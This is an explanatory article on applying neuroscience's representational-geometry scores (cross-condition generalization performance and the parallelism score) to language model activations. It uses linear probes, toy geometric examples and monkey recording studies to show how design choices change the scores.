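# Cross-condition generalization and parallelism scores applied to language model activations

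## Activations, conditions and linear probes

Representational geometry is the study of neural activity as a set of points in space. The activity of a brain or an artificial network in each situation is a point whose coordinates are the numbers in the activity pattern. The distances and angles between points describe how the network organizes the situations. Neuroscientists use three scores to measure this organization. Cross-condition generalization performance tests a decoder for some variable on situations absent from its training data. The parallelism score compares the directions in which a variable shifts the activity in different situations. Shattering dimensionality is the average accuracy of a decoder over every way of splitting the situations into two equal groups. All three require only vectors of numbers, which can be collected from language models in any quantity. Researchers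 have therefore begun to apply the scores to these models, for instance to find out whether a model represents truth the same way for all statements or differently for each topic and phrasing.

### Activations

A transformer, the type of network used in ChatGPT and Claude, splits a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. An activation is the vector of numbers that the model holds at one layer and one token position. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's paper on a family of models with downloadable weights, reports that the smallest model, Llama-3.1-8B, has 8 billion parameters, 32 layers and activations of 4,096 numbers. The largest has 126 layers and activations of 16,384 numbers. A ten-token sentence therefore produces 320 activations in Llama-3.1-8B, or about 1.3 million numbers.

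These vectors usually come from the residual stream, a running total that all the layers share. Each layer has an attention module, which moves information between token positions, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the information at each position separately. Both add their output to the total. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of models, write the step from layer ℓ−1 to layer ℓ as follows, leaving out a rescaling operation:

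h′ = h(ℓ−1) + Attn(h(ℓ−1))

h(ℓ) = h′ + MLP(h′)

The activation at any layer is therefore the token's initial vector plus everything the layers so far have added. An early layer's contribution can remain in the sum many layers after the model last uses it.

A researcher has to choose which layer and token position to take activations from. In a model that processes text from left to right, the activation at a token can reflect only that token and the ones before it, so the end of a sentence is the natural place to look for a property of the whole sentence. Zeng and Wang (2026), in *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models*, used the position just before the model's answer in a learning task borrowed from neuroscience. They left out the first and last layers, where the identity of the current token and the need to produce an output shape the geometry most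 directly. A score applies only to the chosen layer and position, and it can be quite different a few layers later.

### Linear probes

A linear probe is a linear classifier that a researcher trains on activations to report the value of some variable, such as whether a statement is true. It multiplies each number in the activation by a weight, sums the products, adds a constant k, and outputs "true" if the total is positive:

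w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w₄₀₉₆h₄₀₉₆ + k > 0

The points where the total is zero form a flat surface, which is a line in two dimensions, a plane in three and a hyperplane in more. The probe's output depends only on which side of that surface an activation falls on. Training adjusts the probe's weights but does not change the model.

*Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) introduced the tool under that name and observed that features became steadily easier to separate linearly in deeper layers. Many language researchers adopted the method. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviewed it along with criticisms of its baselines, metrics, choice of classifier and reliance on correlational evidence.

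High probe accuracy shows that the activations carry information about the variable, or about something correlated with it in the data. For example, Barez and colleagues note that word frequency correlates with part of speech, so a probe for one may be detecting the other. High accuracy also does not show that the model uses the information. Low accuracy is weak evidence that the information is absent. *Excess Separability* (2026), a paper on detecting benchmark contamination, notes that low accuracy shows only that a linear classifier cannot recover the property at the chosen point.

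Accuracy also gives little information about how a variable is arranged, and this limitation matters most for the three scores. A probe needs one flat surface with the right examples on each side, and very different arrangements of points allow one. For example, a model might put true statements about cities in one region, true statements about animals in an unrelated region, and false statements in two more. In a space of thousands of dimensions, a flat surface will usually still separate the true statements from the false ones. Alternatively, a single consistent shift might lead from every false statement to its true counterpart. A probe trained on both topics may do equally well in both cases, but a probe trained on cities alone would work on animals only in the second case. To tell the cases apart, a researcher must keep track of which kinds of text were used for training and which for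 testing.

### Conditions and dichotomies

The bookkeeping starts with a grid. A condition is one combination of values of the variables in a design. With two variables, truth and polarity (whether a statement is affirmative or negated), there are four conditions. Writing a for truth and b for polarity, with +1 for "true" and "affirmative" and −1 for "false" and "negated", gives:

| Statement | a (truth) | b (polarity) | a·b |
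|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Paris is in Japan | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| Paris is not in Japan | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| Paris is not in France | −1 | −1 | +1 |

A real design has many statements in each cell. The average of their activations is the condition mean, and each activation is that mean plus a deviation. *The geometry of abstraction in hippocampus and prefrontal cortex* (Bernardi, Benna and colleagues, 2020), the monkey study that set out the three scores together, similarly treats each trial as a mean firing pattern plus noise. In a language model, by contrast, the same text gives essentially the same activation every time, so the deviations come from differences between texts, such as the city or the length of the sentence. Decoding accuracy is the accuracy of a probe trained and tested on different examples of the same conditions.

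A balanced dichotomy is a division of the conditions into two groups of equal size, and each such division is a possible variable. Four conditions allow three balanced dichotomies. One splits the table by truth and another by polarity. The third is the exclusive-or (XOR) of truth and polarity, which depends only on whether a and b agree and equals the product a·b. In this table, XOR is +1 when the statement pairs Paris with the right country, whether or not it contains "not". XOR can also be the only variable that predicts an outcome. In *Learning shapes neural geometry in the primate prefrontal cortex* (Wójcik, Stroud and colleagues, 2026), monkeys saw a colour and then a shape. A reward followed blue with a square and green with a diamond but neither of the other two pairings, so neither colour nor shape alone predicted the reward.

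Adding a third two-valued variable, such as topic (cities or animals), makes a 2×2×2 grid of eight conditions. There are 70 ways to choose four of the eight, but this counts each division twice, once for each half, so there are 35 balanced dichotomies. Three are the named variables, three are the XORs of two of them, and one is the XOR of all three. The other 28 follow more complicated rules, such as whether a statement meets at least two of three criteria (true, affirmative, about a city). Zeng and Wang built such a grid from the hidden context, the response and the outcome in their task, and examined all 35. This helps keep the experimenter from reading too much into a named variable's high score, which means less if most of the arbitrary groupings score just as well. The check takes more computation as designs grow, since sixteen conditions allow 6,435 balanced dichotomies.

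### A running example

A small invented example makes the scores easy to follow by hand. It replaces the 4,096 numbers of an activation with three, and puts the four condition means at

(a, b, c·ab)

with a and b equal to +1 or −1. Individual activations scatter around their mean with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.5 in every direction. The number c sets the strength of the interaction component, the part of an activation that depends on a combination of variables and is not a sum of their separate effects.

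The form is less special than it looks. Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, use the fact that any four condition means on a 2×2 grid have a unique expansion

μ(a, b) = m + a·u + b·v + ab·w

where m is the overall mean, u and v are the separate effects of the two variables, and w is the interaction. There are four means and four vectors, so the fit is always exact. To get w from data, add the two means with ab = +1, subtract the two with ab = −1, and divide by four. In the running example m is zero, u is (1, 0, 0), v is (0, 1, 0) and w is (0, 0, c). These three vectors are at right angles to one another, which Yang and colleagues also assume in their theory. A real layer need not oblige.

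At c = 0 the means are the corners of a square with sides of length 2, and the third coordinate contains only noise. A linear probe can separate the left side from the right or the front from the back, but it cannot compute XOR, which requires separating one pair of opposite corners from the other, because both diagonals have the same midpoint. A plane with one pair on each side would need to have that midpoint on both sides at once.

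At c = 0.5, two opposite corners rise by 0.5 and the other two sink by 0.5, which bends the square. A horizontal plane at height zero now separates the XOR groups. The XOR groups are only 1 apart in height, or two standard deviations of the noise, while the groups for a and for b are still 2 apart.

At c = 1, the corners have risen and sunk far enough that all six distances between them are equal, so they form a regular tetrahedron. Someone given the four points without labels could not tell which of the three dichotomies was truth, which was polarity and which was XOR. On the flat square, they could at least identify XOR, because it groups opposite corners.

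| c | Shape | Distance between means that differ in one variable | Distance between means that differ in both | Gap between the XOR groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | flat square | 2.00 | 2.83 | 0 |
| 0.5 | bent square | 2.24 | 2.83 | 1 |
| 1 | regular tetrahedron | 2.83 | 2.83 | 2 |

A probe for a can use the first coordinate alone. That coordinate is +1 or −1 plus noise, whatever the value of c, so the probe has the same decoding accuracy on the square, the bent square and the tetrahedron.

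### Mixed selectivity

The example has one unit for a and another for b. Rotating the figure by 45 degrees around its vertical axis changes the first unit's activation to (a − b)/√2 and the second's to (a + b)/√2. Each unit now responds to both variables, although all distances and angles stay the same. Neuroscientists use the term mixed selectivity when single neurons respond to combinations of variables. The mixing is linear if changing one variable has the same effect for every value of the other, and nonlinear otherwise. *A distributed and efficient population code of mixed selectivity neurons* describes cells with nonlinear mixed selectivity, which were active mainly for one particular pairing of two cues.

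The three scores grew out of this research. *The importance of mixed selectivity in complex cognitive tasks* (Rigotti, Barak and colleagues, 2013) reported that neurons in the prefrontal cortex are tuned to mixtures of several aspects of a task. Describing such neurons one at a time can miss structure that is plain in the population. Bernardi and colleagues studied the population as a whole, and Rigotti and Stefano Fusi co-wrote both papers. *The shape of our thoughts*, an account of later work on the human hippocampus, describes the firing rates of N cells as a vector in N-dimensional space, and an activation is already such a vector.

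Individual units in language models are hard to interpret for a similar reason: many respond to several concepts that seem unrelated. One explanation is superposition, in which models represent more features than they have dimensions, though Barez and colleagues stress that this remains a hypothesis. The scores do not depend on that hypothesis. No operation in the residual stream singles out the axes of individual units, so there is little reason to expect a variable to align with one of them. The scores are based on distances, angles and flat surfaces, so rotating the axes does not change them. Activations are also easier to record in language models than in brains. Bernardi and colleagues could record only a few neurons at once and had to assemble their population vectors from separate trials, whereas anyone with a model's weights can read all 4,096 numbers together.

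## Cross-condition generalization performance

Cross-condition generalization performance (CCGP) is the accuracy of a linear classifier on conditions that were absent from its training data, averaged over the ways of leaving conditions out. If truth has a high CCGP across polarity, a probe trained on affirmative statements also works on negated ones, and vice versa. Neuroscientists had run similar tests before, often on one variable at a time, but Bernardi and colleagues named the score. They also define a variable as being in an "abstract format" if its CCGP differs significantly from the value expected for conditions at random locations.

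### Procedure

To compute the CCGP of one variable:

1. Choose the balanced dichotomy for the variable, such as true against false.
2. Hold out one or more conditions on each side.
3. Train a linear classifier on examples of the remaining conditions.
4. Measure its accuracy on examples of the held-out conditions.
5. Repeat with every other choice of held-out conditions and average the accuracies.

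With eight conditions, each side of a dichotomy has four. Holding out one condition per side gives 4 × 4 = 16 splits, each with six conditions for training and two for testing. Guessing gives an accuracy of 0.5 if the two test conditions have the same number of examples.

Decoding accuracy, by contrast, is measured with training and test examples from every condition. A researcher might train a truth probe on "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in Japan", then test it on "Rome is in Italy" and "Rome is not in Peru". The city is new, but the training data included both affirmative and negated statements. To measure CCGP across polarity, the researcher trains the probe only on affirmative statements and tests it on negated ones.

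When each condition has its own random location in a high-dimensional space, decoding accuracy can be high for every variable, but cross-condition generalization performance is at chance on average. This is because a held-out condition is equally likely to fall on either side of a surface fitted to some of the conditions.

A variable can have a high CCGP under more than one arrangement of the activations. All the true statements could form one cluster and all the false ones another, with no further structure. The conditions could also form a square or a cube, in which case several variables have a high CCGP at once.

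### CCGP in the running example

The four condition means in the running example are at (a, b, c·ab), where a is truth, b is polarity and c is the strength of the interaction. Suppose a researcher trains a classifier for a on affirmative statements (b = +1) by taking the difference between the two means, (1, 1, c) and (−1, 1, −c). The difference is 2·(1, 0, c), so the classifier scores an activation (x, y, z) as x + cz. The threshold is zero because the midpoint of the training means, (0, 1, 0), scores zero.

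The means of the negated statements are (1, −1, −c) for true and (−1, −1, c) for false. Their scores are:

true: 1 − c²

false: −(1 − c²)

Below c = 1, both means are on the correct side. At c = 1 both have a score of exactly zero and the classifier is guessing. Above c = 1 they have changed places, and the classifier labels most true negated statements false. With noise of standard deviation 0.5 in every direction, the accuracy is

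Φ( 2(1 − c²) / √(1 + c²) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Yang and colleagues derived a general formula for the transfer error of this kind of probe, and it gives the same result here. Training on negated statements and testing on affirmative ones also gives the same accuracy, by symmetry.

| c | Decoding accuracy for a, all four conditions | Trained at b = +1, tested on new examples at b = +1 | Trained at b = +1, tested at b = −1 |
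|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| 0.5 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.91 |
| 1 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 1.5 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.08 |

The classifier gets better at affirmative statements as it gets worse at negated ones. The interaction also predicts truth among affirmative statements, so the classifier puts weight on it. That correlation reverses among negated statements, which cannot be detected from the affirmative data alone.

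CCGP also depends on the noise level. With a standard deviation of 0.1 instead of 0.5, the accuracy at c = 0.5 would be 1.00 to two decimals, the same as on the flat square. A CCGP near 1 therefore does not rule out a sizeable interaction.

Scores below 0.5 can occur without a large c. On the flat square, no linear classifier can decode XOR, so its decoding accuracy is 0.5, but its CCGP is 0.02. A classifier trained for XOR on the two true conditions learns polarity, since true affirmative statements have XOR = +1 and true negated ones have −1. This relation is reversed for false statements, so the classifier is wrong nearly every time. A score far below chance is therefore evidence of structure, just as a high score is. In a larger grid, an average of 0.5 can come from some splits near 1 and others near 0, so the individual splits are worth checking.

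### The reversal task in monkeys

Bernardi and colleagues trained two monkeys on a task with a hidden rule. In each trial the monkey held down a button and saw one of four familiar fractal images. The correct action was to release the button for two of the images and to keep holding it for the other two. A correct response earned a liquid reward for two of the images, and for the other two it only avoided a time-out and a repeat of the trial. After 50 to 70 trials the rules changed without warning. The correct action switched for all four images, and the reward switched for two of them. Each set of rules is a context, and no image, action or reward identifies the context by itself.

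The monkeys' accuracy fell well below chance on the first image after a switch, but it was already above chance on images they had not yet seen under the new rules. They must have been inferring the correct responses from the change they had just experienced, rather than relearning the images one by one.

The design has eight conditions, the combinations of context, value (rewarded or not) and action. The researchers recorded 1,378 neurons: 629 in the hippocampus, 414 in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex (DLPFC) and 335 in the anterior cingulate cortex (ACC). They computed CCGP for all 35 balanced dichotomies, training on three conditions per side and testing on the fourth. They did this for two 900-millisecond windows. The early window ended 100 milliseconds after the image appeared, too soon for these areas to respond to it, so the variables there refer to the previous trial. In both windows,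 a linear classifier could decode most of the 35 dichotomies in every area. Far fewer were abstract. Among the three named variables, these were:

| Area | Early window (previous trial) | Late window, 100 to 1,000 ms after the image (current trial) |
|---|---|---|
| Hippocampus | context, value | context, value, action |
| DLPFC | context, value, action | value, action |
| ACC | context, value, action | value, action; context weakly at best |

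The difference between decoding accuracy and CCGP is clearest for context in the DLPFC. In the late window, decoding accuracy for context was about 0.9, but CCGP was at chance. In the ACC in the early window, decoding accuracy for context was also about 0.9, but CCGP was about 0.8. The decoding accuracies alone would not have shown that the two areas represented context differently.

In the running example, an interaction about as strong as the main effect produces the DLPFC pattern. The task gives some reason to expect such an interaction in the monkeys, because they must combine the image with the context to choose the right action. Bernardi and colleagues suggest that nonlinear mixing of the two may explain the drop, but they did not have enough neurons to test this.

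They also tested CCGP on an artificial network where they knew what to expect. The network was trained to classify handwritten digits from 1 to 8 as odd or even, and as above 4 or not. In its last hidden layer, decoding accuracy was close to 1 for all 35 ways of dividing the eight digits into two equal groups, including 33 that were irrelevant to its task. CCGP was significantly above chance only for parity and size. This is good evidence that CCGP can identify the variables a network was trained to output, at least in a small network with two clearly defined outputs.

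### Error trials

The monkeys still made mistakes on roughly a tenth of trials, which allowed a comparison with behaviour. Bernardi and colleagues trained classifiers for context on correct trials and tested them on other correct trials and on error trials, using the early window and 180 neurons per area. The falls from correct to error trials were as follows, with one standard deviation from repeated resampling:

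| Area | Fall in CCGP | Fall in decoding accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Hippocampus | 0.107 ± 0.038 | 0.069 ± 0.108 |
| DLPFC | 0.069 ± 0.030 | 0.063 ± 0.090 |
| ACC | 0.065 ± 0.031 | 0.053 ± 0.098 |

On error trials, CCGP for context fell significantly in all three areas, while decoding accuracy did not fall significantly in any of them. In the DLPFC and the ACC, however, the two falls were almost the same size, and the decoding estimates were about three times as noisy, so a real fall in decoding accuracy could easily have gone undetected. The results therefore do not establish that context information stays intact on error trials and only its arrangement suffers. They link errors to a lower CCGP for context, but do not show that the geometry caused the errors or that CCGP tracks behaviour better than decoding accuracy does.

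### Choices that change the score

Two researchers can compute CCGP on the same activations and get quite different numbers.

Bernardi and colleagues allow one, two or three training conditions from each side of the dichotomy in a grid of eight, and note that more conditions usually give a higher score. Zeng and Wang also trained on three per side for their language models. Alleman, Lindsey and Fusi (2024) used a stricter version in *Task structure and nonlinearity jointly determine learned representational geometry*. They fix the values of all the other variables, train on the one pair of conditions that remains, and test on every other setting of those variables. With three variables there are four settings, so each classifier is trained on one pair and tested on the other three.

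Pairing the conditions this way matters most in small grids. With four conditions, holding out one per side gives four splits. Two of them train at a single polarity, as in the table above. The other two train on opposite corners, such as true affirmative against false negated statements. On the flat square, the boundary between those corners passes through the two held-out corners, so accuracy is 0.5. A perfect square therefore averages 0.74 over all four splits, compared with 0.98 with matched pairs.

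Researchers usually compute CCGP with logistic regression, the difference of means, or a support vector machine (SVM), which looks for the boundary with the widest margin. These classifiers can give different results. For example, if a researcher extends the flat square to a cube, with topic as the third coordinate and the same noise, and trains on the means of three conditions per side, an SVM finds the exact direction of a in all 16 splits and CCGP is 0.98. The difference of means gives 0.87 because leaving out a corner shifts the average of the remaining three, which tilts the classifier whenever the missing corners on the two sides do not match.

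Cross-condition generalization performance can be computed from condition means or from single examples. Bernardi and colleagues describe both options and used single trials for their main results. The choice makes little difference to an SVM if the noise is equally large in all directions. In a language model, the noise consists of differences between texts and is probably not equally large in all directions.

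The effect can be large. When the noise in the third coordinate of the tetrahedron (c = 1) rises from 0.5 to 1.5, a classifier trained on the two affirmative means still weights the first and third coordinates equally, and its transfer accuracy stays at 0.50. Logistic regression trained on plenty of single examples gives the third coordinate one ninth of the weight of the first, so it mostly ignores the interaction and transfers with an accuracy of 0.95. The condition means are as far from parallel as before, but a classifier that accounts for the noise relies much less on the part that fails to transfer. The shape of the noise can also reduce transfer accuracy by pulling an SVM's boundary away from the direction between the means. This shape is hard to estimate in thousands of dimensions from a few examples, and Zeng and Wang sampled only 15 trials per condition by default.

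A classifier can fail to generalize because its threshold is wrong, even if its direction is right. Suppose that polarity also shifts the first coordinate of the flat square, so that the means become (a + b, b, 0). On that coordinate, the means for true and false affirmative statements are now 2 and 0, and those for true and false negated statements are 0 and −2. A classifier trained on the affirmative statements has its threshold at 1, so it labels nearly every negated statement false and its accuracy on them is 0.51.

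The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a random true example scores higher than a random false one, does not depend on the threshold, and here it is above 0.99. Yang and colleagues also avoid the threshold problem by moving the threshold to the midpoint of the held-out pair, which would bring the accuracy back to 0.98. Both methods test whether the direction transfers. For a probe that has to work on unfamiliar text without adjustment, the relevant measure is accuracy at the trained threshold, because it tests the whole classifier.

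Bernardi et al. and Zeng and Wang both z-score their data, dividing each unit's activity by its standard deviation. This stops a few very active units from dominating. But it also rescales each unit's axis separately, so CCGP can change if the activations are rotated before z-scoring. Bernardi et al. did not z-score the activity of the digit network.

### Conditions in text

In the monkey task, the experimental design determines the conditions. Sentences, however, differ in many ways at once, so the researcher chooses which differences define the conditions. Reporting "the CCGP of truth" is therefore incomplete unless the researcher also states what changed between training and testing.

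In the tetrahedron example, the difference of means gives truth a CCGP of 0.50 across polarity. Suppose the researcher instead divides the same statements by topic, with equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements in each topic, and that topic only shifts the activations along a separate direction. A probe trained on cities is then trained on both polarities, so the interaction cancels out of the averages. The probe uses only the first coordinate and transfers to animals with an accuracy of 0.98. The layer's representation of truth is therefore abstract with respect to topic but not polarity.

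Zeng and Wang grouped the activations from eight task states by context, response and outcome, then regrouped the same activations by stimulus and context. With the second grouping, they trained a classifier to tell the contexts apart on one pair of stimuli and tested it on another pair. This second test is closer to what the task requires, because feedback about one stimulus should change the response to the others.

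Other studies define the conditions differently. Chericoni, Diao and colleagues (2026), in *Neural geometry in the human hippocampus enables generalization across spatial position*, recorded neural activity in people chasing prey in a simple video game. Classifiers trained on the position of one character, such as the player's own avatar, transferred to the position of another. In *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026), the conditions are languages. In all five models tested, grammaticality probes succeeded less often on a language they had not been trained on, though each model had some probes that did succeed. The paper acknowledges that pooling all grammatical phenomena within each language hides variation that might explain why transfer fails between particular pairs of languages.

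Pooling is hard to avoid with text, because every condition contains many kinds of sentence. A "negated" condition might include both "Paris is not in Japan" and "It is false that Paris is in Japan", and a probe could work on one form and fail on the other. Splitting the condition would reveal this, but each extra two-valued variable doubles the number of conditions and leaves fewer examples in each.

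A grid also doesn't protect against a property that accompanies the variable in every condition. If the true statements mention better-known countries than the false ones, in affirmative and negated sentences alike, a probe for familiarity will transfer between conditions and look like a probe for truth. Cody Walters, commenting on the preprint by Bernardi and colleagues, raised a similar question about time, since trials from the same context come from the same block. The context switched many times in each experiment, so a slow drift over the session would not have matched the contexts well. For text, the equivalent precaution is to balance the other properties within each condition before training a probe.

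A condition that is new to the classifier may be familiar to the system that produced the activity. The monkeys had met all eight conditions many times, so Bernardi and colleagues have to assume that generalization to conditions left out of the classifier's training is a good proxy for how the animal would generalize to new situations. Studies of language models need the same assumption, because a model's training data already includes a great many negated sentences.

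## The parallelism score and when it predicts transfer

The parallelism score (PS) measures only how the conditions are arranged, whereas cross-condition generalization performance also depends on the noise, the threshold and the choice of classifier. PS is the average cosine between the coding directions of one variable under different settings of the other variables. A coding direction is the difference between the mean activations for the variable's two values, such as the mean for true affirmative statements minus the mean for false affirmative ones. If PS is 1, changing statements from false to true shifts the mean activation in the same direction in every setting. If the conditions are randomly located in a high-dimensional space, the coding directions are nearly at right angles and PS is close to 0.

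Bernardi and colleagues proposed the parallelism score as an alternative measure of abstraction. It is quick to compute because it needs only the condition means, not a classifier. In their recordings it largely agreed with CCGP. In the early window, context, value and action had the three highest scores of the 35 dichotomies in both the DLPFC and the ACC. In the hippocampus, context and value scored highest. Action did not differ significantly from chance there, and it was not abstract by CCGP either. In the digit network, parity and size had the two highest scores.

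### Coding directions and pairings

With four conditions, truth has two coding directions:

d₊ = mean(true, affirmative) − mean(false, affirmative)

d₋ = mean(true, negated) − mean(false, negated)

The PS of truth is the cosine of the angle between d₊ and d₋, d₊·d₋ / (‖d₊‖ ‖d₋‖). With eight conditions, there are four coding directions, which form six pairs, and the PS is the average of the six cosines.

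Because PS is an average, it can obscure a simple pattern in the coding directions. Suppose we add topic to the tetrahedron (c = 1) as a shift along a separate axis. Truth then has one coding direction for affirmative statements and a perpendicular one for negated statements, and neither changes with topic. Two of the six cosines are 1 and four are 0, so PS is 0.33. If the coding direction for truth reversed completely with polarity, PS would be −0.33, the lowest possible average for four directions.

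To compute a coding direction, a researcher has to decide which condition to subtract from which. For truth, it seems natural to match statements of the same polarity and topic. Most of the 35 dichotomies have no natural match, and Bernardi and colleagues did not want to assume one even for the variables they had named. They therefore try all 24 ways of pairing the four conditions on one side with the four on the other, and define PS as the highest average cosine among these pairings. Taking the maximum also raises the score of random data, so a null model must take the maximum over pairings too. The number of pairings per dichotomy rises from two with four conditions to 40,320 with sixteen.

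Alleman and colleagues use a simpler version that doesn't take a maximum. For each setting of the other variables, they compute the difference between the two means, then average the cosines between these differences. This version suits text whenever the labels determine the pairs.

The pairs still need to be chosen carefully, because inserting "not" changes a sentence's polarity as well as its truth. In the running example, "Paris is in France" minus "Paris is not in France" gives the direction (2, 2, 0), and "Paris is not in Japan" minus "Paris is in Japan" gives (2, −2, 0). Their cosine is 0 for every value of c, so a researcher who builds pairs this way would get a PS of 0 even from a perfect square.

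### The score in the running example

The condition means are at (a, b, c·ab). With polarity held fixed, the coding directions for truth are

d₊ = (2, 0, 2c)

d₋ = (2, 0, −2c)

The dot product is 4 − 4c² and both squared lengths are 4 + 4c², so

PS = (1 − c²) / (1 + c²)

The two directions agree in the first coordinate and disagree in the third. PS falls from 1 on the flat square to 0 on the tetrahedron and is negative beyond that.

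Yang and colleagues give the general form. In the expansion μ(a, b) = m + a·u + b·v + ab·w, the coding directions for truth are 2(u + w) and 2(u − w). If u and w are at right angles,

PS = (1 − ν) / (1 + ν), where ν = ‖w‖² / ‖u‖²

Here ν is the strength of the interaction relative to the signal, and it equals c² in the running example. The vector v drops out, so the PS of truth does not depend on how strongly the layer represents polarity. If u and w are not at right angles, the formula no longer holds and the cosine has to be computed directly from the coding directions. In the extreme case, where w lies along u and is shorter, the interaction changes the lengths of the coding directions but not the angle between them, so PS stays at 1.

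Taking the maximum over pairings can hide a reversal when c is large. At c = 1.5, the matched pairs give a PS of −0.38 and the crossed pairs built with "not" give 0, so the maximum is 0, even though the reversal is obvious from the transfer accuracy of 0.08. The reversal is still visible in the maximum for XOR on the flat square, where both pairings give −1.

*The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) defines a linear representation of a two-valued concept using pairs that differ only in that concept. The representation is linear if every difference within a pair is a positive multiple of one vector. Yang and colleagues prove that, for condition means, this is equivalent to a PS of 1. Requiring positive multiples excludes a PS of −1, where the coding directions lie on one line but point opposite ways. PS can therefore measure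 how far a variable is from a linear representation in this strict sense.

### From parallelism to transfer error

Suppose that a researcher trains a difference-of-means probe for truth on affirmative statements and tests it on negated ones. Proposition 1 of Yang and colleagues gives its error rate:

transfer error ≈ Φ( −(‖d₋‖ / 2σ) · PS )

The terms come from following the negated statements onto the probe's axis:

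- ‖d₋‖/2 is the distance from each of the two negated means to the midpoint between them.
- Multiplying by PS gives the part of that distance that lies along the probe direction. If PS is 0, both means land on the same point and the probe has nothing to separate.
- σ is the standard deviation of the negated statements along the probe direction. Noise in other directions has no effect.
- Φ, the cumulative normal distribution, turns the resulting number of standard deviations into the share of statements that noise carries across the threshold.

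The formula assumes that the test scores are roughly Gaussian and that the threshold is at the midpoint of the negated means. In the running example the affirmative and negated midpoints score the same, so the original threshold is already in the right place. With σ = 0.5, the results are:

| c | PS | Length of d₋ | Standard deviations from mean to threshold | Transfer accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
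| 0 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 98% |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 2.24 | 1.34 | 91% |
| 0.8 | 0.22 | 2.56 | 0.56 | 71% |
| 1 | 0.00 | 2.83 | 0.00 | 50% |
| 1.5 | −0.38 | 3.61 | −1.39 | 8% |

Accuracy falls more slowly than PS at first. At c = 0.5, the coding directions are 53 degrees apart, but the probe's accuracy has dropped by only seven percentage points. This is partly because the normal curve is flat in its tail. The interaction also lengthens the coding directions, which partly offsets the lost alignment.

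In a deep network trained on synthetic data, Yang and colleagues found that the formula closely matched the measured error of probes throughout training. They also tested the link between PS and transfer on word pairs in Gemma 4, an open-weight model.

Because the distance is divided by σ, transfer can be nearly perfect even when PS is modest. At c = 0.8, reducing the noise from 0.5 to 0.1 raises accuracy from 71% to 99.8%, while PS remains 0.22. A wider layer can have the same effect. If it contained 25 copies of the three units, each with independent noise, the coding directions would be five times as long and the noise along any one direction would be unchanged. In a language model, differences between texts affect many units together, so extra units probably help less. Even so, a probe in a layer of 4,096 units may transfer well when the coding directions are far from parallel.

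The proposition applies to one training pair and one test pair. With more conditions, putting the average cosine into the formula can give the wrong answer. In the tetrahedron with topic added, the average cosine is 0.33, which gives a predicted accuracy of 83%. But a probe trained on one pair transfers almost perfectly to the other topic and is at chance on the other polarity, so its average accuracy over the three test pairs is 67%. Applying the formula to each pair of coding directions and then averaging the accuracies avoids this error.

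### Where the two scores part

Since PS omits the noise, the threshold and the classifier, each of these can cause poor transfer while PS is 1.

**A shifted pair.** In the earlier example of a wrong threshold, with means at (a + b, b, 0), both coding directions for truth are (2, 0, 0), so PS is 1, but transfer accuracy is only 51%. The proposition doesn't account for this failure because it re-centres the test pair. Transfer accuracy depends on the size of the shift. With means at (a + b/2, b, 0), it is 75% at the original threshold.

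Bernardi and colleagues describe this case as a parallelogram. Truth and polarity both have a PS of 1, but their coding directions are not at right angles. The cosine between the two directions, 0.71 here, shows the problem and is easy to report alongside PS.

Transfer can also be poor when the coding direction is short in the test condition. If the affirmative means are at (±1, 1, 0) and the negated means at (±0.1, −1, 0), PS is again 1, but a probe trained on affirmative statements is only 58% accurate on negated ones. Moving the threshold or training on negated statements would not help, because the layer hardly separates true negated statements from false ones. A probe built from the exact negated means transfers well in the other direction, with 98% accuracy on affirmative statements. Bernardi and colleagues note that such a trapezoid gives the other variable a lower PS, and here the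 PS of polarity is only 0.66.

Noise may differ between conditions, for example if negated statements vary more than affirmative ones. If the standard deviation of negated statements along the first coordinate of the flat square is 2 instead of 0.5, the transferred probe classifies 69% of them correctly. The information is weak in that condition, as it is when the coding direction is short. Comparing the transferred probe with one trained on the test condition distinguishes both cases from a failure to generalize.

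Classifiers that account for noise do not generally use the difference of means. Suppose the noise in x and y, the first two coordinates of the flat square, has a correlation of 0.8. Logistic regression trained on plenty of affirmative statements uses y to cancel some of the noise in x, and scores each statement as x − 0.8y. It is almost perfect on affirmative statements, but y is lower by 2 for negated statements, which adds 1.6 to their scores. The classifier therefore labels most false negated statements true, and its accuracy on negated statements is 51%. A difference-of-means probe ignores y and transfers to negated statements with 98% accuracy.

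Accounting for noise can also help transfer. Logistic regression transferred well on the tetrahedron with extra noise in the third coordinate, even though the parallelism score (PS) is 0.

Sampling error affects both scores, but it can lower PS much more. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, small errors in each coordinate of a mean add up to a long random vector. With the flat square in such a space and noise of 0.5 in every direction, 100 statements per condition would give an estimated PS of about 0.16, when the true value is 1. A difference-of-means probe built from the same data would still be about 79% accurate. With 10,000 statements per condition, the estimated PS would be about 0.95. Activations from real texts do not vary equally in every direction, so the error may be smaller. A researcher can check by estimating one coding direction twice, from separate halves of the texts. Without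 sampling error, the cosine between the two estimates would be 1. If the cosine is low, a low PS is weak evidence that the coding directions are not parallel.

### The choice of inner product

A cosine depends on the scale of each axis. Doubling the third coordinate of the bent square (c = 0.5) turns it into a tetrahedron and lowers PS from 0.60 to 0. The activations still carry the same information, and a linear probe can undo the change by halving its weight on that coordinate.

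Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, classify measures by the transformations that leave them unchanged. Moving the origin doesn't change PS, because the shift cancels when activations are subtracted. Rotation and uniform scaling don't change it either, because they preserve cosines. Stretching a single axis can change a PS of, say, 0.60, but not a PS of exactly 1, because any invertible linear map keeps parallel vectors parallel.

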